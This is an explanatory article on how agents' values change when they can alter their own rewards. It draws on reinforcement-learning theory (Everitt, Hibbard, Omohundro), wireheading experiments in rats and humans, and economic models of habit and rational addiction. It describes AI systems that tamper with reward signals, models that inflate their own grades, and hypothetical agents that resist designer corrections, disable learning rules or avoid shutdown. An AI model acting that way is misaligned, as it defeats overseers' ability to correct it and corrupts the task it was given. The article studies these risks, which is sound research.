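# Stability of values when an agent can reshape what rewards it

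## What does it mean for an agent to change what rewards it?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that picks actions and so affects what happens next, such as a person, a rat or a chess program. Most theories of choice take the agent's aims as given and deal with how well it pursues them. But some agents can also change their aims. People form habits and come to crave things they had once only tried. A program with access to its own code could rewrite its objective, and a language model, which is a program that produces text, can grade its own answers and learn from the grades. The stability of values concerns what happens to the aims of agents like these.

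### Rewards, policies and discounting

In the usual model, the agent acts at each time step, and the environment sends back something for it to perceive. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has seen so far. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, part of what the environment sends back is a number called the reward, and designers build or train the agent to make that number large.

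The reward function is the rule that turns what happens into reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The agent's reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there, so two diamonds and one rock give a reward of 1. The paper distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. The two can differ if, say, the agent alters the program that counts the diamonds and rocks.

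A utility function is the rule an agent uses to score outcomes when it chooses. It is more general than a reward signal because it need not depend on a received reward. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats the reward-seeker as the special case whose utility equals the last reward it received. A knowledge-seeking agent instead gives higher scores to courses of events it had considered less probable, without using any reward.

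Agents that plan over many steps need a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes each later step's reward count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at each of three steps is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. An agent with this factor, choosing between a reward of 5 now and 6 two steps later, values the later reward at 6 × 0.81 = 4.86 and takes the 5. With a factor of 0.95, the later reward is worth about 5.42, so the agent waits. The same arithmetic shows how much an agent can gain by controlling its reward. With a factor of 0.9, honest work that brings 0.6 per step forever is worth 6, while a trick that holds the reward at a maximum of 1 forever is worth 10.

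### Preferences, welfare and the assumption that tastes stay put

Economists usually start from preferences, a person's ranking of options from better to worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry treats them as subjective comparisons of the form "A prefers X to Y". Someone who strictly prefers X to Y cannot also strictly prefer Y to X. Theorists commonly add transitivity, which means that someone who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z. An economist's utility function represents such a ranking by giving higher numbers to preferred options. Since nobody can observe a ranking directly, economists often infer it from choices. According to the encyclopedia entry, we can speak of a machine's preferences only as a reconstruction from its behaviour.

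Welfare is how well things go for a person. Some people measure it by material conditions such as food and shelter, others by mental states such as happiness, and others by how far the person gets what she prefers. Much of welfare economics assumes that if she prefers X to Y, she is better off with X. The economist Amartya Sen objected that people also choose out of commitment to a tradition or a moral rule, so a preference ranking that explains all their choices may be a poor guide to their welfare.

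Economists long assumed that preferences do not change. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2013) notes that rational choice theorists usually take them as fixed and given from outside. The reasons are partly practical. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016) quotes Milton Friedman's argument for a division of labour in which psychologists study how wants form and economists work out the consequences of whatever wants there are. Robert Michael and Gary Becker worried that, without a theory of how tastes form, economists could account for any behaviour by saying that tastes had changed, which would make the explanation empty.

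Jacobs answers that assuming stable preferences is just as flexible as assuming changing ones. With enough added detail, stable preferences can fit any sequence of choices after the fact. For example, if a shopper wants winter boots in January and ice cream in July, at the same prices and income, we can say either that her preferences changed or that she kept a single set that depends on the season.

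The boldest use of that freedom is in Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), which proposed treating tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone. Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker argue that his taste stays the same, but listening builds up "consumption capital", a stock of skill and experience that lets him get more appreciation from each later hour of music. Because appreciation then takes less time to produce, he consumes more of it. Heroin has the opposite effect. Using it today depletes the capital from which the user produces euphoria later, so he may need more of the drug to get even less euphoria. Because the underlying utility function doesn't change, Stigler and Becker can also use it to judge how well off the user is. By that measure, if he correctly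 foresaw the harm and took heroin anyway, he is better off than if someone had stopped him.

That verdict depends at least as much on the assumption as on anything about heroin. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) believes economists kept assuming fixed preferences because they wanted to judge an economy by what its citizens want, without imposing anyone else's values. If the economy shapes those wants, then the standard for judging it depends on the economy itself, which he compares to a measuring rod whose length varies with the length of the table.

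Still, the evidence that people's preferences change is fairly strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites successful explanations of behaviour by habit, imitation and parental influence, shifts in behaviour that go with hormones and blood sugar, and the ordinary experience of outgrowing childhood pleasures. One can redescribe each as a stable taste under new conditions, but it would be odd to insist that an adult who no longer enjoys a childhood game has merely learned new facts about it.

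### Changing the reward signal

An agent could change at least four things: the reward signal it receives, the rule that computes the reward, its own later policy, or its tastes, as a by-product of what it does. These changes have different consequences, but people often confuse them.

Acting on the measurement or delivery of the signal, without doing the task, goes by the name of wireheading. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace the idea to rats with electrodes in their brains, in the work of Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. (The word itself is younger. The novelist Larry Niven wrote from 1969 about "wireheads" who run current into their own pleasure centres, and he explained them by way of the rats.)

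James Olds came to McGill University as a psychologist with little training in surgery, and in one animal his electrode missed its target. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reproduces his account of what followed. Whenever the rat walked to one corner of a box, the experimenter gave its brain a mild electric shock, and the rat kept coming back there. By the next day the experimenters could steer it almost anywhere by rewarding each step with a small shock. They then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms and stimulation halfway down the right one. It ran to the halfway point, stopped and never went on to the food. The first animal, given a lever that delivered the current, pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter switched the current off, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

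Later accounts are more dramatic. Olds described an animal that dozed off once the current stopped, but the 2019 paper on tampering by Everitt and colleagues describes rats that forgot to eat and sleep. Other experiments support the stronger version. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, rats with continuous access to stimulation of one nerve tract may press the lever for 24 hours or more, until they drop from exhaustion.

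The rats may not have enjoyed it. Olds originally took the pressing as a sign of pleasure, but Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, separates "wanting", the motivational pull of a reward, from "liking", the pleasure it gives. In one experiment he cites, people addicted to cocaine worked for doses too small to produce any feeling they could report. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two patients who stimulated regions of their own brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. So the rate of pressing shows how hard an animal pursues the current but doesn't measure how well the animal is doing.

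A human case shows the same gap. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with a stimulating electrode in her right thalamus, deep in the brain. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reprints the clinical details. At the worst point, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family, and developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged for limits on her access to it, but each time she demanded it back after a short break.

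*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested artificial agents that could refill their own satiation signal, which is loosely comparable to a full stomach. Although the total reward available from the signal was provably capped, agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, pursued it in both tasks. They did worse at the task with a signal they could refill than with no signal. A modest penalty for refilling it restored their performance.

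### Changing the rule, the policy or the tastes

An agent that tampers with a signal leaves the official rule alone: diamonds still count for one and rocks against. Changing the rule alters what counts. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself one, which installs a reward function that always returns the maximum. (Their own category of "reward function tampering" is wider, and covers interference with the function's output, so they file the rats there too. They treat feeding false information into the function as a separate problem.)

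In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The program types a command where a move should go, which replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Rewards for winning then make no difference to the program, because the new function ignores them. Its only remaining task is to stop anyone from restoring the old function.

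People have no command for changing what rewards them. The nearest human counterpart is probably adopting a new conviction. Someone who converts to a religion may come to find satisfaction in a day of fasting that she would once have considered wasted, though the fasting itself has not changed.

An agent can change its policy, and so what it will do later, without changing its aims. A drinker who decides to keep no alcohol at home still likes drinking, but he is arranging for his later self to act differently. The machine counterpart is the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial by its current utility function.

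Ordinary learning does not count as a policy change in this sense. A program that plays better after a thousand games can be following the same rule as before, because the rule maps everything the program has seen so far to its next action. The distinction between changing a policy and changing a utility function is also less sharp than it looks. For any policy in the standard model, one can write down a utility function that gives full marks exactly when the latest action agrees with that policy. Installing that utility function produces the same behaviour as adopting the policy, but it also changes how the agent scores its future, which a policy change alone does not do.

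Tastes can also change without anyone deciding to change them. Marshall's music lover goes to concerts for the music, and his appetite for music grows as a result. Whether we call that a new taste or new consumption capital, his later choices differ, though he never set out to change them. The closest parallel in machines comes from how language models learn.

### How reward trains a language model

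A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that determine how probable each possible next piece of text is. When developers train it by reward, the model writes an answer, a grader (a person, a program or another model) turns the answer into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights. In Africa and Ting's experiments, the algorithm subtracted a running average of past rewards from each new one. If the average is 0.5, an answer that earns 0.8 makes similar answers more probable, and an answer that earns 0.2 makes them less probable. Each training run repeated this for 500 rounds. In one condition the reward was the grade the model gave itself, and the models came to grade themselves far more generously without a corresponding gain in accuracy. The model produced text, the grade in that text became the reward, and the reward changed what the model would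 produce next, without the model choosing a new aim at any step. Africa and Ting observed a disposition to award high grades, which doesn't establish that the models had acquired a taste for them.

Changing a model's weights is different from changing the text it reads. Many systems put written instructions before each conversation, and some keep a memory, a file of notes from earlier sessions that the model reads later. Editing either one changes how the model responds without changing its weights. A person can read such an edit and undo it by restoring the old file. A change in the weights affects every later conversation, whatever the instructions, and nobody can tell what has changed by reading the numbers. A model that is allowed to edit its own instructions or memory can therefore alter its later behaviour while it works, without any training. Its weights change only when someone runs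 a training process, though what the model writes during training can influence the result.

Where do the values of an agent with any of these powers end up? A planner that foresees the effects of changing its goals may decline to change them, and theorems describe when it will, but a music lover or a model in training never faces that decision. By what standard can anyone judge the change, when the agent's preferences before and after it may conflict? The woman with the stimulator, for example, asked for limits on it and then asked for it back.

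## Would a rational agent choose to change its own goals?

An agent that can foresee what it would do under different goals has a reason to keep its current goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that this reason applies to almost every sufficiently advanced AI system, whatever its goals. In a talk on the paper, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined a book-loving agent that adopts the goal of burning books at a malicious arsonist's suggestion. It then works against everything it used to want. An agent that foresaw this would reject the suggestion, because to a book lover, becoming a book-burner is about the worst possible outcome. Researchers call this tendency goal preservation.

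A chess program would keep both its goal of winning and its fast processor because it would win fewer games without either. The argument therefore does not require any attachment to goals for their own sake.

Omohundro also had to explain why an advanced system would have a consistent utility function to protect. He argued that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever ending up better off by his own standards. Competitors can exploit such a loop, so a system that inspects its own code has reason to remove it first. By the expected utility theorem of microeconomics, an agent that nobody can exploit in such ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. This part of the argument is looser, since it describes a pressure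 towards consistency but doesn't guarantee that a particular system will become consistent.

He allowed three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function has to be physically stored. An agent that gets utility from the time its stored utility function reads zero does best by overwriting the function. A utility function might take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. And an agent might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and let others see it, because a threat the agent will want to carry out deters attackers better than a bluff. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, give a friendlier version of the third exception, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes it easier for the agent to make deals.

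Omohundro thought the first two cases unlikely to matter. Revenge and contracts are harder to dismiss, since any agent that bargains with others could face them. Both are consistent with the argument, because in each case changing the goal serves the agent's present goal. But they make "a rational agent keeps its goals" only a rule of thumb. The more exact principle is that a rational agent changes its goals when, and only when, doing so serves the goals it already has.

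A few years earlier, Schmidhuber had built that rule into his Gödel machine (*Gödel Machines*, 2003), a program that must prove a rewrite beneficial before making it. The proof must show that making the rewrite now is better than keeping the current code, which would continue searching for better rewrites. Even a rewrite of the utility function has to pass this test. The machine therefore passes over every improvement it cannot prove beneficial. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may never be able to make some useful rewrites, however long it searches.

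### Hibbard's proposition

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard turned the argument into a short proof. In his set-up, a policy maps the history so far to an action and the policy that will choose the next action. The agent picks the pair with the highest expected discounted utility. If a pair that keeps the current policy ties for the highest, the agent picks that one. Hibbard also assumes a constant discount factor and an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program. Under these assumptions, the agent never switches to another policy.

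The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching to a rival policy were strictly better than keeping the current one. The value of a switch is an average over the observations that might come next, so the rival must do strictly better after at least one of them. But after that observation, the current policy picks the best of all available pairs, including the one the rival would have picked. The rival therefore can't do better, so switching is never strictly better than keeping the current policy.

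The agent can still learn about the world. Hibbard points out that an agent improves its predictions by looking back at its history, but judges a change to its utility function or discount factor by looking forward.

The rule about ties matters more than it seems to. Hibbard thought it reasonable, since no agent would bother to modify itself for no gain. But Everitt and colleagues observe in their 2016 paper on self-modification that his statement also holds for an agent that can't tell what a modification will do to it. Such an agent sees every modification as a tie, and only the rule keeps it from picking one at random. Hibbard had shown that leaving itself alone is one of an agent's best options, but it remained to show that the other best options are safe too.

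### Three ways to score a self-modification

In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, each action pairs a world action, such as a chess move, with the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. An agent that leaves itself unchanged selects the utility function it already has. In a variant, the agent selects its next policy directly instead of its next utility function. A utility function gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent adds these numbers up over time with a discount factor γ, so no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ).

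The model makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the agent can carry out any modification at any step, which overstates what real systems can do. If an agent with this much freedom avoids harming itself, weaker agents shouldn't need tighter restrictions. The second is that utility doesn't depend on the act of modification, so the agent incurs no penalty for changing. A designer could add a penalty, but some modifications are useful, such as a rewrite that makes the code faster without changing its behaviour, and it would be hard to write a penalty that exempts only those.

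To choose between actions, the agent has to estimate the value of what follows. That estimate depends on which utility function the agent uses to score later steps and which policy it expects to be following by then. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ in these two respects.

The hedonistic agent scores each later step by the utility function it will have at that time. It therefore aims to rate its situation highly at each step, though the name doesn't imply that it has feelings. The ignorant agent scores later steps by its present utility function, but it predicts its future actions as if it would keep following its present policy even after installing a different one. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts its future actions from the policy it has installed.

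Each agent has its own theorem. Under Theorem 14, if a utility function returns 1 for every possible history, then installing it at every step is an optimal policy for the hedonistic agent, whatever else the agent does. The two-line proof is that no step can score more than 1, so no future can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and the constant function reaches exactly that. The policy is still optimal if the agent foresees how badly it will behave afterwards, because bad behaviour will then score 1 as well.

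Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent gives exactly the same value to two policies that differ only in which successor they install at one step. The agent predicts its later actions from its present policy in both cases, and neither its beliefs nor its utility function depends on past modifications, so it predicts the same future for both. It therefore has no motive to modify itself or to avoid doing so. Everitt and colleagues count it as self-modification when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer, and an ignorant rover would not count the damage as a loss. An agent can have an accurate model of its own hardware and still be ignorant in this sense, because it calculates value as if its policy could never change.

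By Theorem 16, if the realistic agent's initial policy is optimal by its initial utility function, u₁, then at every later step the policy in place picks an action exactly as good, by u₁, as the one the initial policy would have picked. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally so far and is considering a successor policy that would choose badly after at least one possible next percept. The agent gives every possible percept some probability, so the bad choice lowers the expected value, and the same world action combined with the initial policy would be worth strictly more. An optimal choice therefore can't install the bad successor, so the next policy also acts optimally, and the same argument applies to each step after that.

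Unlike Hibbard's theorem, this one needs no rule about ties. The realistic agent may choose at random among equally good options and will still make only harmless modifications. Everitt and colleagues concede that its good performance is close to a tautology, since they measure performance by the same quantity the agent maximises. The useful result is the pair of conditions, because some agents that meet only one of them can ruin themselves.

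"Harmless" describes the agent's behavior, so its utility function may still change. The agent loses nothing by adopting a new function that leads to the same choices, so it has no reason to refuse one. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) similarly argues that agents of this kind have an incentive to give their successors equivalent reward functions, but that the incentive doesn't absolutely guarantee they will. In some of the paper's simulations, the agent fails to preserve its function.

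### The chess program, with numbers

The chess program with a bug in its text interface shows how much the three agents differ. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and honest play earns an average of 0.6 per step. If the program types the command that sets its utility to 1 forever, it no longer has any reason to play well, and its careless play earns only 0.1 per step by the original utility function. At this discount factor, a constant amount per step forever is worth ten times that amount. Counting from the step after the command, honest play is therefore worth 6 and careless play is worth 1 by the original utility function.

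| Agent | Value of keeping the utility function | Value of setting it to 1 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Sets it to 1 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

All three programs have the same options and start with the same utility function. The hedonistic program gets 10 because its future self will give full marks to every position, including lost ones. The ignorant program expects to go on playing at 0.6 whatever it types. Only the realistic program predicts that its future self will play badly and scores that future with its current utility function. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the programs more patient, the figures become 60, 100 and 10, but each program still makes the same choice.

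The designer, who wanted good chess, gets 6 from the realistic program and 1 from the hedonistic one. The hedonistic program may also be hard to switch off if it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores. Everitt and colleagues think this is the worst case, but say such an agent might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down.

### What the theorem does not give

Theorem 16 covers changes to the utility function but not to the signal that feeds it. The chess program's original utility is the last reward it received. A realistic version would not replace that utility function, but it might alter the chessboard program to send a reward of 1 after every move, because that outcome scores highly under its current function. Omohundro makes the same distinction with a chess robot that records its number of wins in an internal register. The robot can gain utility by increasing that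 number without playing if its utility is the number itself, but not if its utility depends on games actually won. An agent can therefore keep its original goal and still wirehead if that goal refers to the signal.

The theorem also holds only for histories that the agent actually reaches. A chess program that always opens by moving the king's pawn could install a successor that plays absurdly after any other first move, because it calculates that those positions will never arise. That does no harm as long as the program makes all its own moves. If someone sets up a different opening for it, the theorem no longer applies to how well it plays. The model also doesn't cover people or other programs that change the agent from outside.

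An agent that protects a correct goal from accidental changes would also protect a wrongly specified goal from its designer's corrections. If the designer had mistakenly rewarded captured pieces instead of wins, the realistic program would predict that a corrected version of itself would capture fewer pieces, and would resist the correction. This is why some researchers look for designs that let people correct the goal.

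Learning can suffer in the same way. Suppose a household robot starts with a utility function that gives the highest score for an empty desk, and its designers expect a learning rule to revise that function whenever the owner complains. The robot's current function gives a low score to a future in which it leaves papers on the desk, so a realistic agent would disable the learning rule to prevent that future. Everitt and colleagues describe this as a risk for any design in which learning changes the utility function itself. If the robot's function had instead rewarded doing what the owner wants, right from the start, a complaint would be evidence about how to score well, and the robot would have a reason to pay attention to it.

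A designer might also make an agent try random actions now and then, to keep it from settling on a false picture of the world. If the chess program makes a random move one time in twenty, and random moves earn 0.1 instead of 0.6, the habit lowers its reward by an average of 0.025 per step, or 0.25 in total. A realistic agent would remove the habit unless its beliefs already predicted that the random moves would make up for this loss, even though those beliefs may be the ones that the random moves could have corrected.

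Many learning systems don't meet the theorem's conditions. According to Everitt, Lea and Hutter, the agent must evaluate predicted futures by its current utility function, it must be able to predict how a modification will affect its later behaviour, and its reward function must not itself favour modification. Model-free learners adjust their behaviour from experience without predicting the future, so they fail the first requirement. Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will act optimally from then on, which makes it much like the ignorant agent. A reward function learned from data may favour modification.

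The training algorithm in Africa and Ting's experiments never checked whether the adjusted model would still do well by the old standard, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the model to keep its goals.

### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Everitt and colleagues show what follows if an agent judges its future by its present utility function, but they don't show that a rational agent must judge it that way. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that it must. They hold that instrumental rationality requires only that we take the means to the goals we have. In one of their examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. Nobody had offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so she never seems to have failed to pursue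 a goal she had at the time.

In a LessWrong thread with the same title as the paper, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic responds with a simplified version of another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic argues that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue and is choosing something that will prevent it. The critic considers keeping the goal a means to achieving it, just like buying the paint.

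Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter says that an agent preserves its goals if it scores all future steps by today's values. If it instead scores each step by the values it will hold at that step, it wants to switch at once to whatever goals are easiest to satisfy, like the hedonistic agent in Theorem 14, rather than being indifferent to change as one might have hoped. Southan replies that this isn't his view either. He argues that giving up a goal need not satisfy anything. It only leaves nothing dissatisfied, because failing to eat cake doesn't count against someone who no longer wants it.

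That makes Ronya indifferent if she counts failures, because she expects none whether she keeps the goal or drops it. If she counts successes, she prefers to keep the goal, since it brings her one slice of cake and dropping it brings none. A planner that adds up utility counts successes. The objection changes little for such a planner, because its behaviour follows from the sum it maximises, whether or not we call that sum rational.

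The objection has more force for agents in general. Omohundro meant his argument to cover almost any advanced system, however alien, so he can't simply assume that the system scores the future by its present goals. Southan accepts that there may be other reasons to expect goals to last. A person who believes that murder is wrong has a moral reason not to become a murderer, and someone whose life would go worse without a certain goal has a prudential reason to keep it. An artificial agent with no moral beliefs and no welfare would lack both reasons. In reply, his critics predict that people will probably build systems that care about their goals in the lasting way humans do. An agent could also give some weight to its present standards and some to its future ones.

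### Agents that make mistakes

An agent that already acts optimally has nothing to gain by rewriting itself. Self-modification is attractive mainly to imperfect agents, so it matters what happens when they can modify themselves. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the realistic agent and the model from 2016 and adds four kinds of error, each limited in size.

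Tětek and colleagues consider four flaws an agent may have. It may choose imperfectly, so that its expected total utility falls short of the best available by up to ε. Its utility function may be wrong by up to ε at each step. It may misjudge the probability of what it will perceive next by up to ε. Or it may be impatient, with a discount factor lower than the right one. For each flaw, they work out how much the agent could be losing at step t, compared with the best it could do from there. They value this loss as of step t, without discounting it back to the beginning.

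| Imperfection | Largest loss at step t | With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | ε / γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, rising to 10 by step 67 |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε / (1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | About 1.65 at every step |
| Too low a discount factor | Depends on both factors | About 8.5 out of 20 at every step, if the right factor is 0.95 |

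Because the agent preserves its goals, its losses from wrong utilities, wrong beliefs or impatience do not grow. In each of these cases the agent optimises perfectly for a slightly faulty standard, so Theorem 16 applies and the agent keeps acting on that standard without making it worse. Suppose the right utility function gives 1 to one action and 0.98 to another, and the agent's own function gives 0.99 to both. The agent may take the worse action every time, losing 0.02 per step, or 0.2 in total. But both actions are equally good by its own function, so it has no reason to become an agent that does anything worse.

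Impatience works in a similar way. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values full utility for the first seven steps at about 5.2 and full utility forever from the eighth step at about 4.8, so it takes the seven steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two options are worth about 6 and 14, so it chooses to wait. The impatient agent's choice is a serious mistake, but the ability to self-modify does not make it worse.

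A constant limit can still be high. For the agent with wrong beliefs, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the guaranteed limit on its loss from 1.65 out of 10 to about 99.5 out of 100, which rules out almost no loss. The further ahead an agent plans, the more chances its small errors have to accumulate within a single plan. The bound for the wrong utility function is useful only if ε is small to begin with, because an agent that keeps a badly wrong goal unchanged also stays within the bound.

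When an agent chooses imperfectly, its loss can grow exponentially over time because it discounts the future. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ at step 1, where γ is the discount factor. An agent that may fall short by up to ε at step 1 can therefore accept a loss as large as ε / γᵗ⁻¹ at step t. If γ is 0.9, this limit grows about tenfold every 22 steps.

Tětek and colleagues construct an example in which this happens. The agent has a good action worth 1 and a bad action worth 0, and it adopts a policy that passes control at each step to a slightly different successor. With a permitted error of ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, these successors can take the good action for 66 steps and then the bad one forever. Measured from step 1, the loss after step 66 is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or slightly less than 0.01, so adopting the policy is within the permitted error. Measured from step 67,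 the loss is all the value the agent could still have obtained.

An equally careless agent that cannot rewrite itself avoids this problem because it makes a fresh choice at step 67. Its error is as small as at step 1, so it still comes within 0.01 of the best available. The agent that can rewrite itself determined that choice much earlier through its rewriting, when the choice seemed to matter very little.

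The same allowance can also permit a disaster that is unlikely rather than distant. With these numbers, an agent could install a successor that becomes useless after one particular observation, which has a one in a thousand chance of occurring. The expected loss is again just under 0.01.

How worrying this is depends partly on why the agent discounts the future. If people care less about later steps too, they have lost almost nothing from the point of view of step 1, as Tětek and colleagues acknowledge. But designers often discount because planning for the distant future takes too much computation, and they may care about step 67 as much as step 1 even though the agent doesn't. More patience delays the decay. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same ε allows total loss only after about 900 steps. But more patience also lets wrong beliefs do more damage, so the safest discount factor for an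 agent with several flaws may be an intermediate one.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every imperfect agent will decay or how fast a typical one would. They assume the agent's errors have a fixed maximum size, whereas a real system might make mostly tiny errors and a few large ones. They also leave out the most obvious remedy, which is for someone to notice the decline and step in.

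Another possible remedy is for the agent to know about its own flaws and become more reluctant to rewrite itself. Tětek and colleagues leave this question open. In their model, such knowledge would not necessarily help, because the agent would have to reason about its mistakes using the same faculties that caused them.

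## Where do tastes settle when they are formed by habit?

Smokers, like Marshall's music lover, usually acquire their taste without deciding to, so goal preservation gives them little protection unless they look far ahead. In economic models of habit formation, where a taste settles depends largely on how strongly past use raises present use and how quickly the effects of past use fade.

### Habits that settle and habits that run away

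Economists represent a habit as a stock, S, which grows with consumption and decays over time. Suppose the stock loses half its value each period and gains whatever the person consumes. If she consumes c = 1 + bS, where b is the extra consumption that each unit of habit brings, the next period's stock is 1 + (0.5 + b)S.

With b = 0.3, a person who starts with no habit builds a stock of 1, then 1.8, 2.44 and 2.95, approaching 5. At that level she consumes 2.5 per period, which exactly replaces the half that fades. Someone who starts at 10 also comes down towards 5, because each period closes a fifth of the gap. With b = 0.6, the stock grows without limit, by more than a tenth every period.

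Each unit of habit loses 0.5 as it fades and adds b through new consumption, so the habit settles if b is below 0.5 and keeps growing if b is above 0.5. This growth depends on habit feeding back into consumption. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005), tastes depend on a fading record of past consumption, and they always converge if consumption stays constant.

Strong feedback can also make both abstention and heavy use stable, with an unstable threshold at a moderate level between them. Suppose that the good has no appeal to a beginner, so that c = 0.6S − 1, or zero if that is negative. A stock of 10 then stays at 10, but any gap from 10 widens by a tenth each period. A person who starts at 9 consumes 4.4 units in the first period, and one who starts at 11 consumes 5.6. After 23 periods, the first has stopped altogether and the second consumes more than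 10 units per period. If nobody can consume more than 12 units per period, the second person's stock eventually settles at 24.

A brief shock can therefore have permanent effects. If the person whose stock starts at 9 consumes two extra units during one stressful period, her stock rises to 10.9 instead of falling to 8.9, and she becomes a heavy user. Von Weizsäcker thinks that when the resting point depends on the starting point in this way, a person is very likely to end up somewhere that is only locally best.

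### Addiction with full foresight

Becker and Murphy (1988) argue in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* that a person who foresaw all this might still become addicted. They build on Stigler and Becker's idea of consumption capital, a stock of past experience that changes while deeper tastes stay fixed. In Stigler and Becker's account, an hour of music benefits a young listener more than it seems to, because it also improves her later listening. An older listener has fewer years in which to benefit, so they expect addiction to music to be stronger among the young.

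Becker and Murphy's consumer has a fixed utility function that depends on her present consumption of the addictive good, her stock of past consumption and everything else she buys. She picks the plan with the highest discounted utility over her lifetime. For a harmful good, she adds the future damage to the market price, and Becker and Murphy call the sum the full price. A bigger stock makes the same dose less satisfying, but it can also make her want another dose more.

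As the stock grows, the appeal of one more unit rises, but so does its full price. Past use raises present use only if the appeal rises faster. Let P be the amount by which a unit of habit raises the appeal of more consumption. Let H be the rate at which the harm from a further unit of habit increases, and F the rate at which the appeal of a further dose falls as consumption rises. If δ is the rate at which the stock fades and σ the rate at which she discounts the future, Becker and Murphy's conditions are:

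- The good is potentially addictive for her if (σ + 2δ)P > H.
- Her resting point is unstable if (σ + 2δ)P > H + δ(σ + δ)F.

Suppose δ = 0.5, P = 0.7, H = 0.5 and F = 1. For a patient consumer with σ = 0.1, a discount factor of roughly 0.9, the left side is 0.77. This is between the limits of 0.5 and 0.8, so she forms a habit that settles. For an impatient consumer with σ = 0.5, a discount factor of about 0.6, the left side is 1.05 and the second limit is 1, so the resting point becomes a threshold. Near the resting point, each unit of habit raises the patient consumer's use by about 0.37 and the impatient consumer's by about 0.64. These increases lie on either side of δ, as in the simple case, but here both consumers plan with full foresight.

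In a purely quadratic version of the model, consumption has only one resting point. Becker and Murphy get both a threshold and a stable high level by letting the feedback weaken as the stock grows. They expect few people to use small amounts of a strongly addictive good, and cite cigarettes and cocaine, which people tend either to avoid or to consume heavily. Alcohol use is spread more evenly, presumably because many people don't find alcohol addictive.

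The theory also gives a reason for quitting "cold turkey". Consumption today is worth more to an addict if she will also consume tomorrow. Once she intends to stop, today's dose loses some of its value, and the stronger the addiction, the more it loses. A rational addict should therefore end a strong addiction faster than a weak one.

Critics objected that addicts who maximise utility ought to be happy. Becker and Murphy reply that many people become addicted because of a divorce, a death or some other misfortune, and would be even unhappier if somebody stopped them from using the drug. The claim about misfortune is plausible, and they cite studies that support it. The claim that users would be unhappier without the drug follows from the assumption that they maximise utility, as does Stigler and Becker's verdict on heroin.

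### Tastes that change unforeseen

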